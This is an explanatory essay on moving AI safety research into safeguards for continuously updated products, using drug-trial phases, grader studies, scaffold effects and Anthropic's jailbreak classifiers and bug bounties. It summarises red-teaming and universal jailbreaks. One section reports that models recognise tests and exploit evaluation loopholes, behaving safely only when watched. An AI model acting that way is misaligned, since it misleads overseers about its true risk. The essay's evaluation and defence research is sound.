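# Moving AI safety research into deployed safeguards when the system is updated continuously

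## How research reaches practice, and why a changing product is a problem

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. A developer may train a model to refuse some requests, place a classifier (a smaller program that sorts text into categories) in front of it, monitor how people use it, or limit who gets access. Many of these measures begin as research, but a research result protects nobody until someone builds it into a product and keeps it working there. Medical researchers have long studied the same process in their own field, where laboratory findings make their way into ordinary care, and a description of its stages is called a translational model.

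A filter that blocks dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, might start as a research paper. Researchers collect dangerous and harmless requests, train a classifier to tell them apart, and report what share of the dangerous ones it catches and what share of the harmless ones it wrongly blocks (the false-positive rate). They also red-team it, using people or programs to try to make it fail. At this stage, the filter has run only on a fixed set of requests, with one model, on the researchers' own machines. An AI company that wants to use it has to make it fast and cheap enough to read every message, choose the score above which it blocks a request, and decide what a blocked user sees. Once the filter is in public use, it has to handle chemistry students whose harmless questions look dangerous, and attackers who reword a refused request until it gets through.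 A few weeks later, the company replaces the model that the filter protects.

Medicine's models cope well with all of that story except its last sentence.

### Trial phases

*Step 3*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, describes how new drugs are tested in people. The developer first files an application with animal data, manufacturing information and study plans. The FDA has 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold. The studies then run in numbered phases.

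| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find how much the body tolerates, and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Efficacy and side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether a specific population benefits; catch rarer side effects | 25 to 30% |
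| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Monitor safety on the market | |

Multiplying those shares shows that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs entering Phase 1 get past Phase 3. According to the FDA, Phase 2 studies are too small to show whether a drug is beneficial. A developer needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it can apply to sell a drug.

Each phase also provides the information needed to design the next. eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, the online text of the federal rule, requires Phase 1 to produce enough information about how the body handles the drug to permit well-controlled Phase 2 studies. Researchers use the Phase 2 data to refine their questions and write the Phase 3 protocols. Phase 3 then provides the basis for weighing the drug's benefits against its risks and for writing the label that physicians read. The phases generally run in order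 but may overlap.

Companies run these trials themselves, but the regulator can refuse to let a product onto the market. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, calls the agency a "veto player" over market entry (Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues, *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft Research podcast). He doubts that companies would run as many randomised trials, or such rigorous ones, without that veto.

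### From T0 to T4

Drug trials cover only the middle of the path. Laboratory work comes before them, and after them comes the slow business of getting doctors to use what works. The labels for the whole path grew piecemeal. Researchers first spoke of "Type 1" translation, from basic research to a clinical application, and "Type 2", from an application to practice guidelines. Westfall and colleagues then proposed a third type for the evaluation of treatments in practice. Khoury, Gwinn and colleagues (2007), in *The continuum of translation research in genomic medicine*, changed "type" to "phase" and added a fourth. They illustrated the set with genetic testing for BRCA mutations, which raise the risk of breast cancer:

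- T1 runs from a discovery to a candidate application. Is there an association between the mutations and breast cancer?
- T2 runs from the application to an evidence-based guideline. How well does a positive test predict disease in women at risk?
- T3 runs from the guideline to practice. What proportion of eligible women get the test, and what are the barriers?
- T4 runs from practice to the health of the population. Does testing women without symptoms reduce breast cancer or improve outcomes?

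Later schemes added a T0 stage for basic research before T1. For the filter, T0 might be a study of how language models represent dangerous topics, and T1 a first working classifier. T2 would be the controlled tests that justify recommending the filter. T3 would be research on whether companies adopt it and run it properly, and T4 research on whether fewer people come to harm.

Most research never gets that far. Khoury and colleagues estimated that no more than 3% of published genomics research dealt with T2 or anything later, though they acknowledged that such shares are hard to measure. They also cite a study that followed "highly promising" basic findings for 15 years, in which 5% led to a licensed clinical use and 1% to actual use for the licensed purpose. Even 15 years after trials had shown that beta-blockers help patients recovering from a heart attack, doctors prescribed them to only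 62% of such patients. These figures are old and come from medicine, so they give no estimate for AI safeguards, but they do show that a finding can be correct, well tested and still mostly unused.

The T labels are hard to apply consistently. In *Classifying publications from the clinical and translational science award program* (Surkis, Hogle and colleagues, 2016), coders from five US research centres sorted papers into T0 to T4 using agreed definitions. In three pilot rounds, the coders were unanimous on between 0 and 14% of the papers. A checklist of concrete questions, such as "Is it a Phase I clinical trial?", raised unanimity to 31%, and agreement among all but one coder from 25% to 67%.

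Researchers disagree even about which stage drug trials belong to. Khoury and colleagues put Phases I and II in T1, Surkis and colleagues move Phase II to T2, and *A framework for clinical and translational research* places all clinical trials in T2 as a compromise. Describing a safeguard as "at T2" therefore tells readers little unless the writer also says which question about it has been answered.

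### Efficacy, effectiveness and implementation

Each of those three questions has a name. Efficacy is whether a safeguard works in controlled tests. Effectiveness is whether it reduces harm in ordinary use, with real users and attackers. Implementation is the work of getting the safeguard adopted, running and maintained in a product at acceptable cost.

Health researchers distinguish efficacy from effectiveness by the conditions of the study. According to *Efficacy and effectiveness trials* (2007), an efficacy trial gives an intensive treatment to similar, highly motivated participants in a single setting under tight control. The paper contrasts this with two trials of bullying prevention, which gave a low-intensity programme to a mixed population at many sites under highly variable conditions. For the filter, the equivalent of an efficacy trial is a fixed list of test requests with known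 right answers. In ordinary use nobody knows in advance which requests are dangerous, and the people sending them react to what the filter does.

Drug law uses these terms differently. In the eCFR, controlled Phase 2 studies evaluate a drug's "effectiveness", where a health researcher would say "efficacy".

Implementation can fail even when the other two are sound. Suppose the filter performs well in tests and in a live trial, but the company then raises the blocking threshold after customers complain, or leaves the filter off in one of its apps. Users of that app have no protection, even though the classifier is as good as before. *Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies* lists adoption and fidelity (whether people deliver the intervention as designed) among the outcomes researchers measure when they study implementation.

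*Effectiveness-implementation hybrid designs* (Bernet, Willens and Bauer, 2013) describes the usual order of study as efficacy first, then effectiveness, with each question studied separately. In 2012 Curran and colleagues proposed combining the questions, partly to move treatments into wide use sooner. Their Type 1 hybrid mainly tests whether the intervention works, but also gathers information about barriers. Type 3 mainly tests a strategy for getting the intervention used, but also collects data on the intervention's effects. Type 2 gives the two aims equal weight. The case for hybrids is stronger for software than for most treatments, because a product that changes every few weeks leaves little time to study one question after another.

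### Four phases for AI in hospitals

Hospitals have already tried to fit AI to the clinical trial model. In 2025, Jacqueline You and colleagues published a framework in *npj Digital Medicine* that sets out four phases for an AI tool: safety, efficacy, effectiveness and monitoring. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes each phase with examples.

In the safety phase, the tool has no influence on care. The team runs it on past patient records, or in "silent mode", where it makes predictions that only the team can see. A language model might read old notes to judge which patients would have qualified for a clinical trial. The team also compares the patients in the training data with those the hospital serves. By the end, the team has a first estimate of the tool's performance, a list of groups for whom it may do worse, and a draft plan for how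 staff would use it.

In the efficacy phase, the team runs that draft in the live hospital. The tool receives data as patients arrive, but its output is still largely hidden. One system at this stage predicted how many emergency patients would need admission. By the end of the phase, the team should have a working data pipeline and thresholds for monitoring, and should know which nurse, physician or pharmacist acts on which output.

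With those in place, the tool can go to several departments or sites for the effectiveness phase, where the team compares it with current care. Stanford and Mass General Brigham piloted software that drafts clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and evaluators compared the drafts with notes clinicians had written themselves. Results from the effectiveness phase give staff something to watch for in the monitoring phase. They track performance, safety and fairness over time, read the comments clinicians leave when they override the tool, and update or withdraw it when its performance drifts.

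The hospital framework's phase numbers do not match those of drug trials. Phase 3 of a drug trial is still a controlled study, which Surkis and colleagues class under efficacy, while Phase 3 of the hospital framework is a test in everyday conditions. The framework's safety and efficacy phases are also hard to tell apart, since a tool in silent mode and a tool with hidden output do much the same thing. There is not necessarily anyone else who can block a tool from moving to the next phase. US health organisations can deploy AI models they built in-house without FDA certification, so the hospital that wants the tool often makes that decision itself.

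More important for a constantly updated product, Anbil and Khot do not specify which phase an updated tool belongs in. It could stay under monitoring or start again in silent mode. They expect tools to be updated but do not describe what evidence is needed after an update.

According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed medical AI, one of the main risks in the field is that people cite studies of very different design as though they all supported the same claim about clinical deployment. A test on old records only supports a claim about how the tool performs on those records, and if the tool has changed since the test, that claim applies only to the earlier version.

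### The fixed-product assumption

One-time approval assumes that the product people use is the one that was tested. The drug rules quoted above do not state this assumption, but they make little sense without it. A safe dose from Phase 1 is useful in Phase 2 only if both phases use the same compound. The FDA's review team includes a chemist who examines how the developer made the drug, whether it is stable and whether its quality stays consistent. Approval is also specific to how the drug is given. "It's a drug and a frequency of administration," Carpenter says in the conversation with Sullivan and colleagues, and he adds the method of administration. If the dose changes, the old trial is no longer enough to justify approval.

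The assumption is easy to meet with a tablet, since a factory can make the same molecule next year, but software doesn't stay the same by default. Timo Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen who appears in the same podcast, points out that the algorithms in AI-enabled medical devices can improve during a product's lifetime, so new evidence might move a device into a lower risk category as well as a higher one. He wants regulators and developers to be able to spot changes and react to them quickly. Some regulators authorise certain future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

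Minssen's point counts against freezing the product to solve this problem. A frozen filter's test results would stay valid in a narrow sense, but attackers would keep learning how to get around it, and its flaws would go unrepaired. Updates help keep a safeguard useful, but after an update, the evidence that justified the safeguard comes from an earlier version.

### What can change, and how fast

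Here, a "version" means one exact combination of model weights, system prompt, classifiers, tools and settings. A product's name is usually a poor guide to its version, because the company can change each of these parts separately.

- Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. New weights change how the model answers whatever the filter lets through.
- The system prompt is the standing text that a company places ahead of each conversation. Staff can edit it in minutes.
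- Classifiers include the filter itself. Engineers can retrain it or simply move its threshold.
- Tools are the outside functions a model can call, such as web search or a program that runs code. A model with web search can bring in dangerous text that was never in the user's request.
- Routing is the set of rules that decides which model handles which request. If a company starts sending short questions to a cheaper model, a filter tested with the larger one now guards a different system.

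A product can therefore become less safe even when its filter stays the same. Suppose the filter misses a share *m* of dangerous requests, and the model answers a share *c* of the ones it misses. The share of dangerous requests that get a dangerous answer is then *m* × *c*. With invented numbers, if the filter misses 5% and the model answers 10% of those, 0.5% of dangerous requests succeed. If a new model answers 40% instead, 2% succeed, four times as many. A loss of safety or quality from one version to the next is called a regression. Rerunning the filter's own test would not reveal this one, because *m* is still 5%.

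Drug trials take much longer than the time between AI model releases. If "several months" means about six, the first three phases take between two and six and a half years of study time when run in sequence. A company that released a new model every six weeks would go through about 17 versions in the shorter period and 56 in the longer. Phase 3 alone, at one to four years, would span between 8 and 35. Counting only new models also understates how often the product changes. A company that replaced its weights four times a year and edited its system prompt once a month would have up to 16 version changes a year, not counting changes to classifiers, tools or routing rules.

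In a discussion with Sullivan and colleagues, Chad Atalla, an applied scientist at Microsoft, said that AI evaluation had nothing equivalent to a Phase 3 trial, and that such studies cost too much and take too long to hold up the release of each model. He would like someone to fund them anyway and let them run in the background, to find the slow effects that short tests miss. But by the time a two-year study finished, users would no longer have the product it tested. Its findings would still be useful if they concerned something that stayed the same across versions, such as how people respond to being refused. Researchers would need to recheck any finding about how often a particular filter and model let a dangerous request through.

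## Testing whether a safeguard works under controlled conditions

A controlled test is the quickest way to learn about a safeguard because researchers can run it without involving customers or waiting for harm to occur. They send the same requests to a model with and without the safeguard and compare the answers. They mainly measure how much harm the safeguard prevented and how many harmless requests it interfered with. Both results can vary greatly depending on how they run the test.

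### The steps of an efficacy test

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a simple safeguard for medical chatbots, an instruction added to the prompt. It tells the model to list the evidence it has and the evidence it lacks, judge whether it has enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis if it doesn't.

The test starts with a definition of the harm. Afrasyab's is "unsafe overconfidence", which means giving a definite diagnosis or treatment plan based on insufficient or contradictory information. According to the paper's introduction, the answer must also fail both to admit uncertainty and to ask for what is missing, but according to its methods section, either failure is enough. An answer that admits uncertainty but asks for nothing is therefore safe under the first definition and unsafe under the second, which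 can change the final percentage.

A test set needs harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, preferably harmless ones that look dangerous. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used 500 prompts, of which a model should refuse 125 and answer 375. Afrasyab took physicians' questions and diagnostic cases from public datasets and removed details from some. A safe model should hold back on the incomplete ones and answer the rest.

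The test compares how the same model answers the same request with and without the safeguard. Afrasyab at first ran the two conditions on largely different questions, which left few pairs to compare, and so generated a new panel of 300 questions for each of four models, giving 1,200 pairs of answers. Pairing matters because some questions are much harder than others, and a safeguard tested mostly on easy ones would look better than it is.

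Researchers need to record which model version produced each answer during the run. Gringras had to throw out 2,000 answers that were supposed to come from Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

The next step is grading the answers, which Afrasyab did with a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano. It classified 49.3% of the answers as unsafe without the instruction and 24.7% with it. Of the 1,200 pairs, 348 had an unsafe answer only without the instruction and 52 only with it, so the unsafe rate fell by (348 − 52) / 1,200, or 24.7 percentage points.

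The last step is to report what the safeguard makes worse. On complete cases with a known diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. It barely fell for GPT-5.5 but dropped 58 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The unsafe overconfidence score alone would make the safeguard look like a clear success, but a model that refused every question would score even better on it. Misuse filters have the same problem. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies publish false-positive rates on benign prompts next to their safeguard scores.

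### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose the nerve-agent filter faces 3,000 dangerous requests and blocks every one. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If each request gets through with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^3000. By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

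(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. With 3,000 trials, *p* is about 0.1%, so a filter that lets through one dangerous request in 1,000 would still block every request in the test about one time in 20.

That 0.1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But if a product receives a million dangerous requests, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the researchers would need 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

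The trials also have to be independent, and in test sets they often aren't. Researchers might write 100 dangerous questions and have a program reword each one 30 times. If the filter treats all rewordings of a question alike, the test amounts to 100 trials rather than 3,000, and the limit is 3%.

Attackers are a worse problem for the rule, because it covers only requests like those in the test. By the same arithmetic, someone who tried 3,000 random variations against a filter with a 0.1% failure rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better than random, because they can use what they learn from each refusal to change the next attempt. Once they find something that works, they can reuse it and share it, so a filter that fails on 0.1% of test requests may fail on nearly all of the attackers' later requests.

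Adding more trials of the same kind does not solve this problem. Navaie (2026) argues more broadly in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can establish a general-purpose system's overall probability of failure, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. One alternative is to measure the effort needed to get past the safeguards. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has red-teamers estimate this effort. Their estimates depend on how skilled they were and what they knew at the time, but they do measure work an attacker would have to do.

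### The grader

The size of Afrasyab's gain depends on the judge. It was 24.7 points with the first judge, but 13.1 points when a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the same answers by the same rules.

Three physicians then graded samples of the answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. Measured against the physicians' majority, the first judge caught every unsafe answer but passed only 55% of the safe ones. Those figures can't be used to correct the headline result, because they can't hold for all the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 45% of safe answers everywhere could not have reported an unsafe rate as low as 24.7%, so this one must have been more accurate on some kinds of answer than on others. Afrasyab concludes that researchers should treat scores from such judges as evidence of direction and relative size, not as true rates.

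A judge might also reward the look of an answer. The safeguard makes the model write under headings such as "EVIDENCE MISSING", which a judge could mistake for caution. To check, Afrasyab ran two more versions on a smaller set of questions, with the same headings but different instructions. The unsafe rates were:

- 46.7% with the standard prompt;
- 37.7% with the headings and no instruction either to hold back or to commit;
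- 22.9% with the full safeguard;
- 79.8% with the headings and an instruction to commit to a definite answer.

Answers under identical headings scored anywhere from 22.9% to 79.8%, so the judge was responding to their content. The headings alone account for 9.0 points of the reduction on this set, and the instruction to hold back accounts for another 14.8.

Simpler graders can produce false findings or reverse the direction of an effect, as well as get its size wrong. Gringras compared a language-model judge with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. The program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For one finding about the model DeepSeek V3.2, it showed a fall of 14.2 points where the judge showed a rise of 3.6. An earlier version of the paper used the keyword program, although Gringras had committed in advance to using the judge. By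 reading the raw answers next to their scores, Gringras also found that a faulty text-matching rule had produced a false gap of 48 points on a test of factual recall.

### The software around the model

Most published safety scores come from testing a model on its own, with one answer to each prompt. Many products put the model inside a scaffold, software that splits up tasks, calls tools or asks for a second draft. Gringras tested how much scaffolds change safety scores, using the February 2026 versions of six models and four sets of questions. The sets covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and refusals.

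Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, called ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the draft, and the first copy may revise it once. In the third, called map-reduce, the model breaks the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results. Gringras published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data, and counted a difference of up to two percentage points as no practical change. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

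| Set-up | Safe answers | Change from direct (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

On average, two of the scaffolds made almost no difference, and the third added one unsafe answer for every 14 questions. But these averages combine effects in opposite directions, so a company that relied on them could ship a less safe product without knowing it. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. On the refusal questions, it cut GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless prompts from 57.1% to 37.1%, an improvement, but it also cut Llama 4's refusals of unsafe prompts from 94.4% to 83.2%.

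Part of the map-reduce loss comes from the test itself. Three of the four question sets are multiple choice, and when the model split a question into parts, the answer options rarely reached the calls that worked on those parts. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on five models. Four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none.

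A separate experiment with 4,400 answers compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Sycophancy scores were 19.6 points higher in the open-ended version, and bias scores 4.8 points higher. The two versions also had different graders, so the gaps combine the effects of format and grader. Either way, readers can't infer from a model's 94% score on a bias test how it would score on the same questions in another form.

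These results are limited because the scaffolds were simple, the models are several months old, and Gringras did not test anything as severe as help with weapons. Claude Opus 4.6 also built much of the test software while being one of the models under test. Leaving it out reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points, which is still well outside the two-point margin. The exact figures will not carry over to other products, but a company that sells the same model as a chatbot and inside a coding agent still has two configurations to test. GovAI likewise recommends that companies report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, instead of once per model.

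### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Suppose a hypothetical model gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests in ordinary use, recognises 90% of test requests as tests, and never gives a harmful answer when it recognises one. Testing would show a failure rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more test requests would only make researchers more confident in the wrong number. Researchers cannot easily observe what share of tests a real model recognises.

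A model's ability to recognise tests matters more for some safeguards than others. There is no obvious reason why a separate classifier that scores each message would treat a test message differently from an identical real one. Safety training is more likely to be affected because it relies on the model's own behaviour, which may change when the model recognises a test. If the model without safety training also behaves well when it recognises a test, comparing the two versions will make the training appear to have no effect.

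Researchers can make test requests look more like real ones by copying the length, spelling mistakes and untidy context of ordinary use. They can also check whether the model's written reasoning mentions being tested, though a model might recognise a test without writing that down. Navaie takes the most sceptical position, arguing that a pass may itself be evidence of deception. Taken literally, this claim would be impossible to test, since passing and failing would both count against the model. It is more useful as a reason to look for independent evidence, such as how the model behaves in real use.

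### Guidance for developers and researchers

According to GovAI, AI developers have no agreed way to judge whether their safeguards are effective. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* does set out a five-step procedure for evaluating safeguards against misuse.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. AISI advises developers to add which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming.
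2. List the safeguards. AISI separates those that stop a user from getting harmful output, those that keep dangerous people from getting access, and those that keep the other two kinds working over time.
3. Gather evidence. This can include red-teaming of single components or the whole system, tests on fixed datasets, and automated attacks. Outside parties should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer collected.
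4. Plan regular reassessment, because new ways around a safeguard appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and write the justification down. AISI sees value in giving it to outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive parts removed.

This summary is based on AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which comes with a template of questions for developers to answer. The fourth step makes the procedure better suited to a changing product than a single approval would be. But that step is mainly a response to new attacks, and developers also have to decide what to retest after they change the product.

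AISI's guidance is for companies about to deploy a model, while Navaie's proposal, ECAISA, covers the research claims that come earlier. It has eight principles and a three-level rubric that journals, funders and laboratories could use to score a paper. Navaie argues that safety researchers have to show that something does not happen, which takes different evidence from showing that a system can do a task. A safety researcher learns less from a score of 99.9% than from a close look at the 0.1% of cases that failed.

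In a pilot study of how far current practice falls short, Navaie coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external red-teaming of its main claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such independent verification runs from zero to 27.8%. The sample is very small and Navaie coded it alone, but a larger study with a second coder is under way. The pilot still suggests that a developer who adopts a promising safeguard from the literature will often be the first outside party to check it.

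The code is meant to let others inspect and dispute the evidence. Navaie does not claim that a paper that follows the code describes a safe system.

### What outsiders can test

A small group can do much of this. Gringras and Afrasyab are each the only named author of their paper, and both used models that anyone can pay to use. A small group can define the harm, publish its plan in advance, run paired comparisons, use judges from two different companies, have people check a sample of the grades, and release its code. It can also repeat someone else's test, which by Navaie's count is what the field lacks most. One obstacle is restricted data. Afrasyab had to replace a planned set of hospital records because the terms of access forbid sending the data to outside companies.

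Outsiders most often get stuck on the comparison without the safeguard. Afrasyab could run it because the safeguard was an added instruction, which anyone can leave out. A researcher who builds a new filter can also test the model without it. But measuring how much a company's own safety training or filter contributes requires a version of the model without it, and for a closed model only the developer can supply one. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses models before release, asks developers for copies without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got past them. It also asks for copies as close as possible to the version the public will get, including the tools and safeguards.

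Without that access, an outsider who gets a refusal can't always tell whether the filter or the model produced it. The company may also change either one during the test. Outsiders can learn even less about identity checks, account bans and user monitoring, because those depend on records that only the company holds. GovAI notes that today's evaluations largely omit access controls and monitoring.

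Even with more access, a group testing a filter for chemical or biological weapons needs realistic dangerous requests and people qualified to judge the answers, and it can't publish the requests or the answers in full. Navaie's proposal addresses this with four levels of disclosure, so that a reviewer could examine material left out of the public version of a paper.

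## Turning a research safeguard into a production one

A filter can pass every controlled test and still be unusable because it refuses too many ordinary customers or costs too much to run on every message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have published detailed accounts of how they dealt with this problem. Anthropic built filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind built detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks. Both had to redesign their first attempts substantially.

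### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of writing a prompt that gets a model to answer something it should refuse, and it is universal if it works on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so someone without training would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

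The method starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training uses the list to write example questions and answers. Other programs translate and reword the examples, and rewrite some in the form of known jailbreaks. The researchers then train two classifiers on the results. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a threshold. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and generate new training data.

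Anthropic built the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected. It then invited 405 people to attack the system through a bug bounty, which offered up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten dangerous questions. About 183 took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

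One report seemed at first to show that the output classifier had failed. The classifier had worked, but a bug in the surrounding software could let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers had deliberately favoured robustness, and they call the resulting refusal rate impractically high. To lower it, they expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and made the training data more varied. They also switched to a smaller, cheaper model for the classifiers.

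| | Prototype | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Model protected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Main evidence | Thousands of hours of human red-teaming | Automated jailbreak attempts |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

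In the automated tests, the revision cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. These are good results, but the strongest evidence comes from people who spent weeks trying to break the prototype for prize money. Almost everything that defines a version changed between the prototype and the revision. Some of the prototype's robustness may also have come from its strictness, since a filter that refuses nearly half of all traffic will stop many attacks along with the harmless requests.

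Sharma and colleagues checked part of this by applying the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons and replaying a random tenth of the bug bounty prompts. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype. But people had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and an attacker facing the new system would have written different ones. This wider version also refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic usually quotes.

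A public test followed in February 2025. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people who got the system to answer at least one of eight chemical-weapons questions spent a combined 3,700 hours or so on the test. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but then four people did, one of whom had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not specify whether the test used the same build as the paper's revised system. It also made attacks easier by giving participants instant feedback from an automated grader and leaving the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, a more usable system failed after roughly as much effort as the prototype had withstood, as one would expect if the prototype's strictness had helped it resist attacks.

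### The second generation

Anthropic redesigned the classifiers after further red-teaming found new ways past them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust, but it used 50% more compute than their own build of the first generation.

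Splitting the work into two stages brought the cost down. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate one. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check that the user never notices, so engineers can make that stage oversensitive.

The final version uses a linear probe for the first stage. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example using Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

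Training the probe took two adjustments. One odd token with a high score could stop a harmless answer, so the researchers average the score over 16 tokens. The other problem is that each training label applies to a whole conversation, while the probe has to judge a conversation that is still going on. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout that paragraph. To avoid this, the researchers give each position *t* in the text a weight proportional to

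exp(*z*ₜ / *τ*),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score and *τ* controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions with low scores then hardly affect training, so there is little penalty for treating the opening as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty.

When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

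final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the pair let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, without affecting what users saw. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage.

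The researchers compared this system with the three before it. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
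| First generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the added compute at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

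The gain in robustness is less certain, because the final system's rate is calculated from a single vulnerability. If that system were as easy to break as the first generation, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. Even if the queries were independent, which they weren't, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. For the last two systems, Anthropic also changed the red-teaming conditions by replacing half of the questions, giving participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and paying more for universal attacks. These changes probably helped the attackers, which makes the low count more impressive but harder to compare with earlier results.

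No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-stage version without the probe either, but experts outside the programme found some with a lot of effort and automated tools. More skilled attackers could therefore still succeed when bounty participants find no universal jailbreak.

### Why 0.38% and 0.05% are not comparable

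In its summary of the second generation, Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. The arithmetic is right, but the two figures measure different things.

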